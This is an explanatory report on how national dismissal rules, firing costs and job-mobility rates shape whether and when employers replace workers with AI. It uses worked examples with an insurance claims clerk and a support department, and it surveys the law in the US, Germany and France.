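# Employment protection and national differences in AI job displacement

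## Dismissal rules and labour-market fluidity across countries

Employment protection legislation (EPL) consists of rules on dismissing workers and using temporary contracts. Its strictness varies widely among rich countries, which affects what happens to people whose work artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Even when AI can do most of a job, the employer still has to decide to dismiss the worker, and the law determines much of the cost of doing so.

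A hypothetical claims clerk at an insurance company has four years' service and an open-ended contract, meaning one with no end date. The company has just bought an AI system that can settle most claims. In the United States the clerk probably works at will, the default arrangement under which an employer may dismiss a worker without giving a reason, though not on prohibited grounds such as discrimination. *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026), the latest comparison of such rules by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that a dismissed American with four years' service is due no notice pay and no severance. The company could dismiss the clerk immediately. Discrimination aside, the clerk would have a case only if a contract promised more security or, in certain states, if the employer's assurances about job tenure amounted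 to an implied contract.

In Germany the company must consult the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before dismissing the clerk. If the council objects and the clerk sues, the clerk can require the company to keep them on past the notice period until a court gives its final decision. The company bears at least part of the burden of proof in that case. Germany has no single labour code. *German Labour Law* (2026), an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists federal legislation, collective agreements, works council agreements and case law as sources of the rules.

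The German company can still dismiss the clerk, but at a higher firing cost, which is economists' term for the total burden of severance pay, notice, procedure, delay and legal risk. Either company could also avoid dismissals by not replacing people who quit or retire. This is called attrition, and its speed depends on how often people in the country change jobs.

### Exposure and displacement

Most estimates of how many jobs AI threatens measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement is a narrower category, the work that people lose because AI does it, whether an employer dismisses them or never offers the job.

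The International Monetary Fund classifies 60% of jobs in advanced economies as exposed to AI. *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring national welfare, compares this figure with the evidence on actual layoffs, which is limited. Among the G7 countries, only the United States has a comparable published series of job cuts that employers attribute to AI. *GAGI* also cites an OECD estimate that 27% of jobs in member countries are in occupations at high risk of automation, ranging from 18.3% in Sweden to 33.6% in the Slovak Republic. These percentages describe the kinds of work people do and do not measure how many jobs employers have cut.

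*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores 236 occupations in five regions by how far AI agents could carry out their tasks. Judicial occupations score high because software can do legal research, document analysis and case management, but the score leaves out the constitutional protection of US federal judges' tenure. The paper's main result is that the same occupations reach a given risk level two to three years later in regions that adopt AI more slowly. This lag comes from the model's adoption curves, not from records of job losses, so it only indicates how long a delay might be if firms adopt at the assumed speeds. Any delay caused by dismissal rules would be separate, and looking for one requires a measure of those rules.

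### How the OECD scores the rules

The standard measure of how strict dismissal rules are is a set of OECD indicators that run from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive). OECD staff compile them from their own reading of statutes, collective agreements and case law, with help from national officials and country experts.

For the dismissal of one worker on an open-ended contract, the score is the plain average of four components:

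- Procedure covers what the employer must do before giving notice and how long that takes. At the lenient end a manager can simply tell the worker; at the strict end a third party has to authorise the dismissal.
- Notice and severance pay enter at nine months, four years and twenty years of service. A month of severance counts for slightly more than a month of notice, because a worker under notice can still produce something.
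- The unfair-dismissal rules cover what counts as a fair reason, how long the probationary period lasts, how much compensation a court can award and whether it can give the worker the job back.
- Enforcement covers the deadline for filing a claim, who bears the burden of proof, whether an outside body validates the dismissal beforehand, and whether a worker who leaves by agreement can still draw unemployment benefits.

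A second score covers collective dismissals, in which a firm dismisses several workers at about the same time for economic reasons. The OECD works out what the rules demand when a firm dismisses 10, 45 and 120 people within a month and averages the three results. The overall score then gives the individual-dismissal score a weight of 5/7 and the collective one a weight of 2/7. An invented country with 2.8 for individual dismissals and 3.5 for collective ones would get

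(5/7 × 2.8) + (2/7 × 3.5) = 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0.

Replacing a worker with software is ordinarily an economic reason for dismissal, as opposed to a personal one such as poor performance. In the index, economic reasons make up half of the individual score and all of the collective score, or about 64% of the total (5/14 + 2/7). Roughly a third of a country's overall score concerns other kinds of dismissal, so two countries with the same total could treat an AI-related redundancy rather differently.

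A separate indicator covers temporary contracts, which include fixed-term jobs and assignments through a work agency. It gives equal weight to the rules on hiring for a fixed term, the rules on using agency workers and the cost of letting a fixed-term contract expire. That cost is small nearly everywhere. In ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, employers can also use any number of short contracts in a row, which lets them end the employment at virtually any time.

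### Where countries stood in 2025

The 2025 update covers 36 countries and describes the law on 1 January of that year. All the English-speaking common-law countries are in the less restrictive half for open-ended contracts, while 13 of the 21 civil-law members of the European Union are in the stricter half. Denmark, Austria, Hungary, Estonia and Switzerland are European exceptions, with low scores for individual dismissals.

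The table lists eight countries in the order they appear in *It is easier to fire and hire workers in the US* (2024), a chart by the investment firm Apollo that ranks 40 countries by the previous edition's overall score for open-ended contracts. The order should still be roughly right for these eight, since Georgieff reports substantial changes in that score between 2019 and 2025 only for Austria, New Zealand, Portugal and Greece. The right-hand column gives one rule for each country from the 2025 review.

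| Country | Place in Apollo's chart (1 = strictest of 40) | A rule in force in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 5 | Compensation for unfair dismissal runs from 6 to 36 months' pay |
| France | 9 | Firms with 50 or more employees need official approval for a mass dismissal |
| Spain | 16 | Employers may use temporary contracts only for temporary needs |
| Germany | 21 | The employer must consult before dismissing even one worker for economic reasons |
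| Japan | 28 | A worker has more than two years to claim unfair dismissal |
| Denmark | 31 | A worker must file a claim before the dismissal takes effect |
| United Kingdom | 33 | Protection against unfair dismissal starts after two years' service |
| United States | 40 | No notice or severance pay is due at four years' service |

Germany, the strict example in the opening comparison, is near the middle of the list, so comparing only Germany and America covers about half the range. Small differences between countries' scores mean little, as the OECD itself warns, because it bases the scores on mostly qualitative information.

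At four years' service, the average notice period across the OECD is 1.3 months and average severance is 1.1 months' pay. In Türkiye the two total six months. Both rise with tenure, severance faster than notice, so on average the law makes long-serving workers several times as expensive to dismiss as recent recruits. Georgieff's ratios imply about 0.8 months of notice and 0.3 of severance after nine months in a job, compared with roughly 2.7 and 3.7 months after twenty years.

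Dismissal rules vary with the number of workers dismissed as well as with their tenure. Thirty-one of the 36 countries regulate collective dismissals more strictly than individual ones. Employers must wait an average of 30 days before giving notice in a collective dismissal, compared with 9 days when they dismiss a single worker for economic reasons. Once the number of dismissals passes a threshold, employers must also consult a third party or get its authorisation, except in the United States, Chile, Costa Rica and some Canadian provinces. Elsewhere, an employer that replaces a whole claims department at once will face a slower procedure than one that removes the same posts one at a time, at least in countries where the threshold applies to dismissals within a short period.

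### Reforms from 2019 to 2025

In the decade after the 2008–2009 financial crisis, many governments loosened the rules on dismissing permanent staff and left the rules on temporary contracts roughly unchanged. Between 2019 and 2025, virtually no country significantly cut protection for permanent staff, and many tightened the rules on temporary contracts.

Greece is the main exception on open-ended contracts. Since June 2021, Greek courts can, if either side asks, award compensation on a fixed scale instead of ordering reinstatement. Greece's score fell significantly, even though it also raised notice and severance for blue-collar workers in 2022. Scores rose in Austria, which gave blue-collar workers the same notice as white-collar staff; in New Zealand, which made reinstatement the standard remedy wherever possible and reasonable; and in Portugal, which added five days between telling a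 worker of a dismissal and carrying it out.

A country's index score can stay the same even when its dismissal rules change. Since October 2022, Swedish employers have no longer had to wait for a court's provisional ruling when a worker contests a dismissal in advance. This makes the procedure simpler but leaves employers more open to a claim afterwards, and the two effects cancel out in the index. The Netherlands extended severance pay to workers with under two years' service and cut it for those with more than ten, which changed the relative cost of dismissing each group but again had no net effect on the score.

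Spain went furthest in restricting temporary contracts. From March 2022 it abolished its most flexible and widely used fixed-term contract and required employers to show a temporary need. Permanent contracts rose from about 74% of employees' jobs at the end of 2021 to 84% in early 2024. Less than a fifth of this rise came from "intermittent" permanent contracts, which guarantee no minimum hours, although critics had expected firms to move people onto them. Australia limited fixed-term work in the same role to two contracts and two years, Norway removed the option of hiring for up to a year without a justification, and Mexico banned agency work. Italy and the Netherlands eased some limits on temporary hiring, in each case alongside or soon after measures that had the opposite effect.

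Permanent office staff in most OECD countries entered the period of rapid AI adoption with about the same protection they had in 2019. Where the law changed, it mostly made it harder for employers to use temporary staff in their place. Legislators meant these reforms to reduce labour-market dualism, the split between well-protected permanent workers and temporary workers who are easy to let go.

### What the index leaves out

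An earlier edition of the review, the OECD's *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (2020), states that the indicators measure employers' costs, not how well workers are protected. The two overlap, but a long dismissal procedure adds to an employer's costs even when the worker gains little from it, and unemployment insurance can protect a worker well without raising the score.

The index takes account of how judges have interpreted the law, but not how easily workers can reach a labour court or how long a case lasts. Georgieff explains that these could raise or lower firing costs, because a slow court keeps the employer in doubt for longer but also discourages workers from suing. The index includes collective agreements that cover a country or a sector. An agreement between one insurer and its staff that ruled out redundancies for three years would not change the national score,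 though it might matter more to a claims clerk there than any statute.

The indicators also leave out whole groups of workers. They describe private firms with 35, 150 and 350 employees, so public servants and people in very small firms may face other rules. The self-employed have no dismissal protection to measure. Some of them do the same work as employees but are contracted as self-employed, and courts in Spain, France and elsewhere have been reclassifying platform workers as employees case by case.

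Employers also do not always comply with the rules. Spain already had fairly strict limits on temporary contracts before 2022, yet between 24% and 27% of its employees were on such contracts from 2015 to 2021, among the highest shares in the OECD. This was partly because the rules were unclear and partly because temporary workers who hope for a renewal have little reason to take their employer to court. Latvia shows the opposite mismatch. Ending a fixed-term contract there costs an employer virtually nothing and permanent staff have fairly strong protection, which ought to make temporary hiring attractive, but only 2.4% of employees had a fixed-term contract in 2024, against an OECD average of 11%.

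The United States has some of the loosest rules overall in the index but scores high on enforcement, mainly because its deadlines for claims are long. A long deadline counts as strict because the employer can be sued for longer. The median OECD country gives a worker two months to claim unfair dismissal, while American deadlines vary by state and reach four years in California and Texas and six in New York. These deadlines apply only to workers whose written or implied contract restricts dismissal. An ordinary at-will employee has no such claim to file, and a worker who does have one bears the whole burden of proof. The high enforcement score therefore does not mean that American workers can readily contest a dismissal.

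### How often people change jobs

Labour-market fluidity refers to how often firms hire and dismiss workers, and how often workers quit or change jobs, rather than to the laws governing dismissal. It matters here because it determines the pace of attrition. If a fifth of a department's staff leave every year, an employer that stops hiring will shrink the department by 20% in twelve months without dismissing anyone. If only 5% leave each year, the same reduction takes more than four years.

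Low fluidity in turn raises firing costs. If 20% of staff leave each year, a job lasts five years on average; at 5%, it lasts twenty. Notice and severance rise with length of service, so a country where people seldom change jobs will have more workers who are expensive to dismiss, even if its dismissal law is identical to its neighbour's.

Europeans switch jobs much less often than Americans, and European firms restructure much more rarely than American ones, according to *Eurosclerosis at 40* (Schoefer, 2025), which examines whether labour-market institutions help to explain Europe's weaker economic performance. *The Era of the U.S.-Europe Labor Market Divide* (Jung and Kuhn, 2011) found that between 1980 and 2004, German workers moved from a job into unemployment at a quarter of the American rate, and unemployed Germans found work at a fifth of the American rate.

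Unemployment figures barely reflect a difference of that size. When unemployment is steady, as many people lose jobs each month as find them, so the number of unemployed per employed person equals the job-loss rate divided by the job-finding rate. Germany's job-loss rate is about a quarter of America's and its job-finding rate about a fifth, so its ratio is only about a quarter higher. If America has 5 unemployed people for every 100 in work, Germany has about 6.25. Yet German workers are far less likely to lose a job, and those who do stay unemployed about five times as long. These figures end in 2004 and exclude direct moves between jobs, so they illustrate the pattern but should not be used as current rates.

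It is well established that dismissal rules reduce movement in the labour market. OECD economists reviewed many studies, both within and across countries, and found that stricter rules lower both dismissals and hiring, with little effect on total employment. Unfair-dismissal rules appear to matter more than notice or severance. Voluntary quits also fall, probably in part because a worker who leaves a long-held job gives up accumulated severance rights and starts again at the bottom of the scale. No one has settled how much of the transatlantic gap the rules account for, and Schoefer presents labour institutions only as a potential cause of Europe's economic lag, alongside fragmented capital and product markets.

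Labour markets can be fluid even where dismissal rules are strict. Before 2022, Spain had strict protection for permanent staff, but a quarter of employees were on fixed-term contracts, so firms could shed staff quickly by letting those contracts lapse. In Italy, firms with more than 15 employees face stricter rules than smaller firms but often show higher mobility, according to research that TUAC's *Employment Protection Works* (2026) cites. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and argues against loosening protection, so it has a stake in the finding. One explanation is that larger firms use temporary contracts to get round the rules. TUAC favours the explanation that small employers with weak unions hold wages down when business is poor, while larger ones, bound by collective agreements on pay, adjust the number of staff. A simple comparison of mobility cannot distinguish between these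 explanations, because firms on either side of the threshold differ in size and union strength as well as in the rules they face.

Denmark's system, known as flexicurity, combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and help finding new work. The OECD's employment protection score covers only the dismissal rules, so it places Denmark close to the United Kingdom. A Danish clerk who loses a job to an AI system may be about as easy to dismiss as a British one but have a quite different experience of unemployment.

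Labour-market fluidity counts both people who leave for a better job and people who are dismissed. TUAC cites a 2025 OECD finding that voluntary moves between jobs raise productivity, while involuntary moves largely offset the gain. A wave of AI layoffs could therefore make a country's labour market more fluid without any of the benefit economists usually have in mind when they recommend mobility.

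## How firing costs change the decision to replace a worker

Suppose the claims clerk earns 60,000 euros a year and an AI system can do the same work for 40,000. The insurer would save 20,000 a year if the 40,000 covers all the system's costs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a model of when organisations swap people for AI agents, includes possible implementation, monitoring and compliance costs in the cost of using AI. If paying someone to check the system's decisions adds 5,000 a year, the saving falls to 15,000.

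The insurer gains from dismissing the clerk only if the savings are worth more than the firing cost. To compare the two, it has to convert the yearly savings into a single sum.

### The dismissal rule

Future savings count for less than present ones, partly because a euro in five years is worth less than a euro now. The clerk might also have quit before then, and the insurer could have given the work to AI without dismissing anyone. A saving in year five is therefore a gain from dismissing the clerk today only if the clerk would otherwise still be there.

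Call the yearly saving s, the discount rate r, the yearly quit rate q and the firing cost F. A euro saved t years from now is worth e^(−(r+q)t) today, and adding this up over all future years gives a simple rule. Dismiss now if

s / (r + q) > F.

With a discount rate of 5% and a quit rate of 10%, replacing the clerk is worth 20,000 / 0.15, or about 133,000 euros. *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) estimates that firing costs in large restructuring plans average 7 months' pay in the United States and 31 in Germany. At those averages, firing the clerk would cost the American insurer 35,000 euros and the German insurer 155,000 euros, so only the American insurer dismisses the clerk.

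Under this rule, replacing a clerk breaks even when the annual saving equals (r + q) × F. The American insurer needs to save at least 5,250 euros a year, about 9% of the clerk's salary, while the German insurer needs to save 23,250 euros, or 39%. If an AI system saves an amount between these two, the American insurer will replace its clerk and the German insurer will not.

Now cut the quit rate to 5% and leave everything else alone.

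| Firing cost | Quit rate | Value of saving 20,000 a year | Break-even yearly saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (7 months' pay) | 10% | 133,000 | 5,250 | Dismiss |
| 155,000 (31 months' pay) | 10% | 133,000 | 23,250 | Keep |
| 35,000 (7 months' pay) | 5% | 200,000 | 3,500 | Dismiss |
| 155,000 (31 months' pay) | 5% | 200,000 | 15,500 | Dismiss |

When quit rates are low, the German insurer dismisses the clerk too, because paying 155,000 now costs less than waiting for the clerk to leave. Strict dismissal rules also reduce voluntary quits, which partly offsets their deterrent effect. But low quit rates also mean longer service, which can raise the firing cost. If the firing cost in the last row rose above 200,000, or 40 months' pay, the insurer would keep the clerk.

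AI could itself lower the quit rate. A clerk who sees every insurer automating claims has fewer jobs to move to and may well stay in their current one.

### Vacant posts carry no firing cost

If the clerk retires or takes another job, F is zero, so any saving is enough. A system that saves only 3,000 euros a year would not justify a dismissal in any row of the table, but it would justify leaving the post empty in every row. Dismissal rules protect the person who holds the job but don't make the employer fill it after that person leaves.

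Standard models of labour demand include a region where firms neither hire nor fire, so staff numbers fall only as workers leave. *Firm Dynamics, On-the-Job Search* calls this the "natural wastage" region. A higher firing cost widens it. For the German insurer with a 10% quit rate, the region covers every AI system that saves up to 23,250 euros a year per clerk.

At a constant quit rate of 10% a year, half of today's clerks will have left in about six and a half years. At 5%, it takes about thirteen and a half. In practice, recent recruits leave more often than people with twenty years' service, so the last posts would take longer to empty than they would at a constant rate. But if AI keeps its cost advantage, the German claims department eventually becomes as small as the American one.

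### Fewer dismissals and fewer hires

In the example so far, the clerk already has the job. An employer deciding whether to hire someone has to consider what it might later cost to fire them, and a high firing cost is a reason to hire fewer people.

Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, worked out how strong that reason is, using a model with realistic values for the largest European countries. In the model, firing costs discouraged dismissals more than hiring and slightly raised average employment in the long run. This surprised people who blamed job protection for Europe's unemployment, but it follows from the same logic as the dismissal rule. A firm faces the whole cost when it dismisses a worker, but when it hires one, the cost is years away and disappears if the worker quits first. Even if the German insurer knew it would want to dismiss a new clerk in five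 years, the expected cost today would be 155,000 × 0.9⁵ / 1.05⁵, or about 72,000 euros.

The result depends on what employers expect. Chen, Snower and Zoega (1999), in *Firing Costs*, reproduced it for a firm that is simply unsure about future demand. They then modelled a firm with a worse outlook, facing a 20% chance in each period that demand drops by 30% and a 5% chance of an equal rise. For this firm, higher firing costs cut hiring substantially and prevented hardly any dismissals.

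When a firm expects trouble, firing costs discourage hiring because the firm wants staff it can dismiss. They do less to prevent dismissals, because they affect that decision in two ways that partly cancel out. A higher firing cost makes it more expensive to dismiss a doubtful worker today. It also makes it more expensive to dismiss them later if things get worse, which gives the firm less reason to keep them now. When Chen and colleagues assumed a coming boom instead, the pattern reversed, and firing costs mainly prevented dismissals.

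Their shocks are to demand for a firm's product, not to technology, but an insurer that expects AI to handle most claims within three years is in a similar position with every clerk it might recruit. Strict protection would then discourage it from hiring permanent clerks even before AI could do the job, and would save few existing clerks' jobs. An insurer that expects cheaper claims handling to bring in a lot of new business, some of it needing people, is closer to the boom case. Only data, not the theory, can show which of these describes most employers.

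### When lower wages cancel severance pay

Much of the firing cost goes to the worker. The dismissal rule treats it as money the employer simply loses, so accounting for the payment to the worker changes the analysis.

Edward Lazear argued that severance pay would have no effect on employment in a frictionless labour market. Garibaldi and Violante restate his argument in *The Employment Effects of Severance Payments with Wage Rigidities*. Suppose the law entitles an insurer's new clerk to severance with an expected present value of 6,000 euros. The insurer can lower the starting salary by 6,000 euros in total, and the clerk can accept this because the severance rights are worth the same amount. The insurer's expected cost is unchanged, so it has the same incentive to hire.

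Real markets are not like that, and Lazear did not think they were. His analysis of European data in *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990) suggested that severance requirements reduce employment, making people already in work more likely to keep their jobs and newcomers less likely to get one.

Part of the firing cost, such as lawyers' fees and fines, goes to neither the employer nor the worker, so no bargain over wages can cancel it. Economists call this part a firing tax. Garibaldi and Violante estimated the cost of dismissing a blue-collar worker with eight years' service from an Italian firm with more than 15 employees around 2005. If a court found the dismissal unfair after a year-long case, the employer paid about 41 months' wages, 27 to the worker and 14 to lawyers, the state and the health insurance system. The expected cost was much lower, at just under 19 months' wages,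 because about half of cases settled and courts found only about half of dismissals unfair. The worker's share of the expected cost was higher, at 81%, because a settlement turns some of the money that would have gone on fees and penalties into compensation.

Wages also have to be free to fall. If a minimum wage or a sector-wide pay agreement stops the insurer from offering new clerks less, severance pay acts as a real cost of hiring and can raise unemployment. Garibaldi and Violante find that employment protection reduces unemployment if only existing employees' pay is rigid. In their data on 17 OECD countries from 1960 to 2000, unemployment was higher where strict employment protection coincided with centralised wage bargaining, as they had predicted for unions that set pay for both new and existing employees.

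AI complicates this because the wage discount has to be agreed when the worker is hired. A clerk who started in 2015 agreed a salary when few insurers expected software to settle most claims ten years later, so that salary is very unlikely to have allowed for the risk. For staff like this, the firing cost is a real obstacle to dismissal, although the two sides can still negotiate a payment for leaving.

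### Productivity and employment in the whole economy

Bentolila and Bertola looked at the decisions of a single firm. Hopenhayn and Rogerson (1993), in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation*, modelled an entire economy in which jobs constantly disappear at some firms and appear at others, and reached a much less favourable result. In their model, a tax on job destruction equal to one year's wages reduced total employment by roughly 2.5%. It also reduced welfare by the equivalent of more than 2% of consumption, because fewer workers moved to firms that had more use for them. A year's wages falls between the two firing costs in the clerk example, but the model treats the whole amount as a tax, whereas in the Italian estimate most of the money went to the worker.

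An employer in that model can always dismiss someone by paying. In many countries the law also limits how quickly an employer can dismiss people, whatever it is willing to pay. *Labor Market Fluidity and Aggregate Productivity* (Kudoh and Miyamoto, 2026) models this limit. Some employees become unproductive, for instance because technology has changed the skills their job needs. The firm can dismiss only a fraction of them each period and must pay them the same as everyone else until they leave. If the yearly chance of dismissal were 20% and the quit rate 10%, a redundant clerk would stay about three and a half years on average, or ten years if dismissal were impossible.

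Using values for Japan, Kudoh and Miyamoto find that easier dismissal raises productivity, output and wages and barely changes unemployment, because firms also open more vacancies and people find jobs faster. The unemployment result depends on the assumption that a worker who is unproductive at one firm can be fully productive at the next. This fits a clerk who never got used to a particular company's systems, but not one whose whole occupation AI can do. When a technology reaches every insurer at about the same time, new hiring would probably offset less of the job loss.

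### The value of waiting while AI gets cheaper

Even when replacing a worker passes the dismissal test, waiting might be more profitable for the employer, especially if AI will be cheaper next year.

The German insurer with 10% quits can gain more by waiting to dismiss the clerk, even when dismissal already pays. If the AI system would save 15,000 euros this year and a cheaper version would save 25,000 a year from next year, dismissing the clerk now brings savings worth about 157,000 at a cost of 155,000, a gain of about 2,000. Dismissing the clerk in a year's time is worth about 10,000 today. The insurer loses a year of modest savings, but it delays a large payment and might avoid it altogether if the clerk quits in the meantime. When savings rise steadily, the best time to dismiss is when the current year's saving reaches the break-even figure, here 23,250. The American insurer's savings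 passed its break-even figure of 5,250 long ago, so it gains nothing by waiting.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for delay. *Uncertainty and Unemployment* (2016) summarises the general principle that being able to wait has value when a decision is costly to reverse and the future is unclear. Suppose AI saves 25,000 euros this year and from next year will save either 40,000 or 10,000 a year, with equal probability. For the German insurer, dismissing now has an expected gain of about 12,000. Waiting is worth about 48,000, because the insurer will then pay the firing cost only if the system turns out well. The American insurer should still dismiss now (132,000 against 113,000 for waiting), since even the bad outcome would justify its much smaller firing cost. High firing costs therefore deter employers from replacing workers when the savings are small, and also make them wait for proof that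 the technology works.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), by the investor Tewari, makes a related argument about AI systems, using a model of a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The irreversible cost in the model is the money spent on integration and redesigning work, and dismissals are not included. Faster progress can make full deployment less attractive relative to waiting if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. Leaving aside what the firm learns by using AI, this happens when the probability that the firm will want to deploy next year is higher than the share of next year's improvement that today's system could absorb. A pilot is often the best choice, as long as what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. High firing costs make a pilot more attractive still, because an insurer, for example, can run one without dismissing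 its existing clerks.

It is hard to say how much cheaper AI will get for a given job. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices of the cheapest class of language models halved about every 1.1 years, while prices at the top of the range showed almost no such trend. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, expects providers to keep part of their savings, and notes that AI agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per task as an ordinary chatbot. If a cheap model can settle claims, its price may already be so small next to a salary that further cuts barely change the saving. Supervision and integration would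 then make up most of the bill, and the token price data give no evidence that those costs are falling nearly as fast.

Employers also have reasons not to wait. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), competing firms automate more than is good for them as a group. Displaced workers spend less, but most of the lost sales fall on other firms, so no firm has enough reason to hold back. More competition makes this worse. The only remedy that works in the model is a tax on automation set to reflect the harm to others. A firing cost is a poor substitute because employers can avoid it by automating vacant posts.

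### A simulated labour market with AI applicants

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated dismissals and hiring together in a market of 300 people and 25 firms that each start with eight positions. AI systems then enter the market and apply for openings as workers do, and firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. The model treats "employing" an AI and buying it as software as the same thing, since either way the AI fills a position at a certain cost per period.

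Firms also replace people they already employ. For a firm to do this, the saving per period, multiplied by 12, must exceed the firing cost. This is a simpler version of the dismissal rule above, with a fixed horizon of 12 periods in place of a discount rate and a quit rate.

With AI at 70% of the human wage, 12.2 fewer people had jobs at the end than in matching runs without AI, and unemployment was 4.1 percentage points higher. To separate the effect of dismissals from that of AI filling openings, Fofanah raised the firing cost until no dismissal could be profitable. AI still reduced employment by 5.0 people, because it took openings that people would otherwise have filled. Allowing dismissals accounted for the other 7.2. Firms dismissed about 22 people per run, and all but about four of them were back in work by the end. The 7.2 therefore includes both the dismissed people who stayed unemployed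 and the effect of sending all those dismissed back to compete with AI applicants for the remaining openings.

When AI costs exactly as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody because they would save nothing, yet 27.7 fewer people have jobs and unemployment is 9.2 points higher. With cheap AI, firms expand to 312 positions and hire people for some of the new ones, but at equal cost they have only 277. AI still gets many of the openings, partly because each system applies to five firms per period while a person applies to about one. Limiting AI to one application per period lowers the unemployment effect only to 8.5 points, because AI applicants also never fail a screening or hold out for better pay.

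Fofanah chose the wage, the firing cost and the number of firms to show a mechanism, not to match any country, so none of these numbers is an estimate for a real economy. In some runs, unemployment is about 32% after AI arrives. The results also depend heavily on how much more customers are assumed to buy when prices fall. AI adds 7.2 points to unemployment if they respond weakly and 0.3 if they respond very strongly. The split between 7.2 and 5.0 could be quite different with other values, so a government cannot use it to estimate what share of displacement a dismissal law would prevent.

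The simulation leaves out two things that matter for the theory above. Wages never change, so lower starting pay cannot offset a firing cost. Firms also ignore future firing costs when they decide whether to open a position, which removes the discouragement to hiring that Lazear found in the European data. The 5.0 jobs lost through hiring all went to AI applicants, and the loss might well be larger in a model where employers also worried about being unable to dismiss people later.

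## What the law requires when AI is the reason for a dismissal

Suppose a company wants to close a department of 500 customer-support agents at one site because it has an AI system that can answer customers' queries. Every agent has four years' service and an open-ended contract, and the company has a few thousand other staff. The company has to work through its legal obligations one at a time, although economic models reduce them to a single firing cost. The first question is usually whether using AI is a lawful reason to dismiss anyone.

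Few governments have written special rules for dismissals caused by AI. The OECD working paper *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* reviewed the G7 countries, the EU and parts of Latin America, and found that they mostly apply existing labour law to AI.

### The United States

The American company does not need a reason to dismiss the agents. Employment is at will in every state except Montana, and replacement by AI is not a prohibited ground, according to The Next Web's *Firing a worker because an AI can do their job is illegal* (2026). The agents could still sue if, for example, the company chose them because of their age, or if a union contract restricted layoffs.

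A layoff of this size falls under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. Employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff to the staff or their union, the state and the local government. The company does not have to consult any of them or offer the agents other jobs. Federal law does not require severance, though New Jersey requires a week's pay per year of service in mass layoffs. A company that fails to give notice owes each agent up to 60 days' pay and benefits, about what it would have spent keeping them on for the notice period.

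### What every EU employer must do

In the European Union, Directive 98/59 sets minimum requirements for collective redundancies. In most member states, the rules apply at a site with 300 or more staff once an employer plans at least 30 redundancies within 30 days. The employer must tell workers' representatives in writing why it wants the cuts, how many people will go and how it will choose them. It must then consult them, aiming to agree on how to avoid or reduce the dismissals and how to retrain or redeploy people. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals cannot take effect until at least 30 days after that notification.

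The company has to negotiate seriously, but under the directive it can go ahead without an agreement. National law determines what counts as a valid reason, how much severance is due and whether officials can block the plan.

### Germany

A German employer with more than ten staff needs a justification for dismissing anyone with over six months' service. To dismiss the support agents, it would cite "urgent operational requirements", and giving their work to an AI system can qualify. Labour courts check only whether the decision was plainly irrational or arbitrary, whether the company actually carried it out, and whether the agents' work has gone. The company must also offer any suitable vacancy, including jobs an agent could do after reasonable retraining. If it keeps some agents, it must choose whom to dismiss from comparable staff based on length of service, age, dependants and disability.

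The employer must inform and consult the works council while still planning to introduce AI, well before any dismissal. The council can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. If the system can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, as support software that logs every conversation usually can, the employer needs the council's consent, and a conciliation board decides if they cannot agree. This gives the council considerable influence over how the company uses the software, but no general veto over replacing people with it.

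Once the company proposes the cuts, it has to negotiate with the council over whether, when and how to make them. The council cannot stop the closure, but it can insist on a social plan to compensate the people who lose their jobs, and the conciliation board can impose one. The company must also consult the council on each of the 500 dismissals, and any dismissal made without that consultation is void.

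German law has no general right to severance. Half a month's pay per year of service is a common starting point, which would give each agent two months' pay, and large companies often pay much more. An agent has three weeks to sue. An agent who wins is still an employee and can claim back pay, although most cases end in a settlement.

### France

French law lists technological change as an economic ground for dismissal in its own right, so the company does not have to be losing money. But it must try to retrain the agents and offer them suitable vacancies in its group's French companies.

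The company also needs a job-protection plan covering redeployment, training and other support, because it has at least 50 employees and is dismissing at least ten. It can agree the plan with unions or write its own. Either way, it must consult the social and economic committee, France's equivalent of a works council, and the labour administration must approve the plan. Officials check the procedure and the quality of the support, while the labour courts decide whether the economic reason is genuine.

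Approval also makes a dismissal harder to challenge in court. Georgieff lists France among the countries where a mass dismissal is less open to challenge than an individual one, partly because officials have approved it and partly because workers have less time to sue. Advance approval also makes a later claim less likely to succeed in Austria, where the works council must approve every dismissal, and in the Netherlands, where the public employment service or a court must.

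Each French agent would get one month's pay in severance and two months' notice. If a court found no real and serious reason for the dismissal, it could award an agent with four years' service three to five months' pay. If the employer went ahead without an approved plan, the dismissals would be void, and the agents could ask for their jobs back or for at least six months' pay.

The committee also has a right to be consulted before the company introduces new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's pilot of AI tools, which staff were already using, until the consultation had finished. A French employer that starts using AI without consulting first could therefore be ordered to stop before it has dismissed anyone.

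### How long the steps take

The table counts from the day the company announces its plan. It adds the delay before the employer can give notice to the notice due at four years' service. For mass dismissals, it assumes the OECD's average notice for individual dismissals.

| | Before notice | Notice | First departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average, one worker | 9 days | 1.3 months | About day 49 |
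| OECD average, mass dismissal | 30 days | 1.3 months | About day 70 |
| United States | None | 60 days | Day 60 |
| Germany | No fixed length, often months of negotiation | At least 1 month | Depends on the negotiations |
| France | Up to 4 months' consultation, then 15 to 21 days for approval | 2 months | About day 200 if consultation takes the full 4 months |
| China | 30 days' warning to the union or all staff | None further in a mass layoff | About day 30 |

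The French company could be paying the agents for over six months after announcing its plan, more than three times as long as the American company. That is still short compared with the years it might take to shrink the department by attrition.

### China

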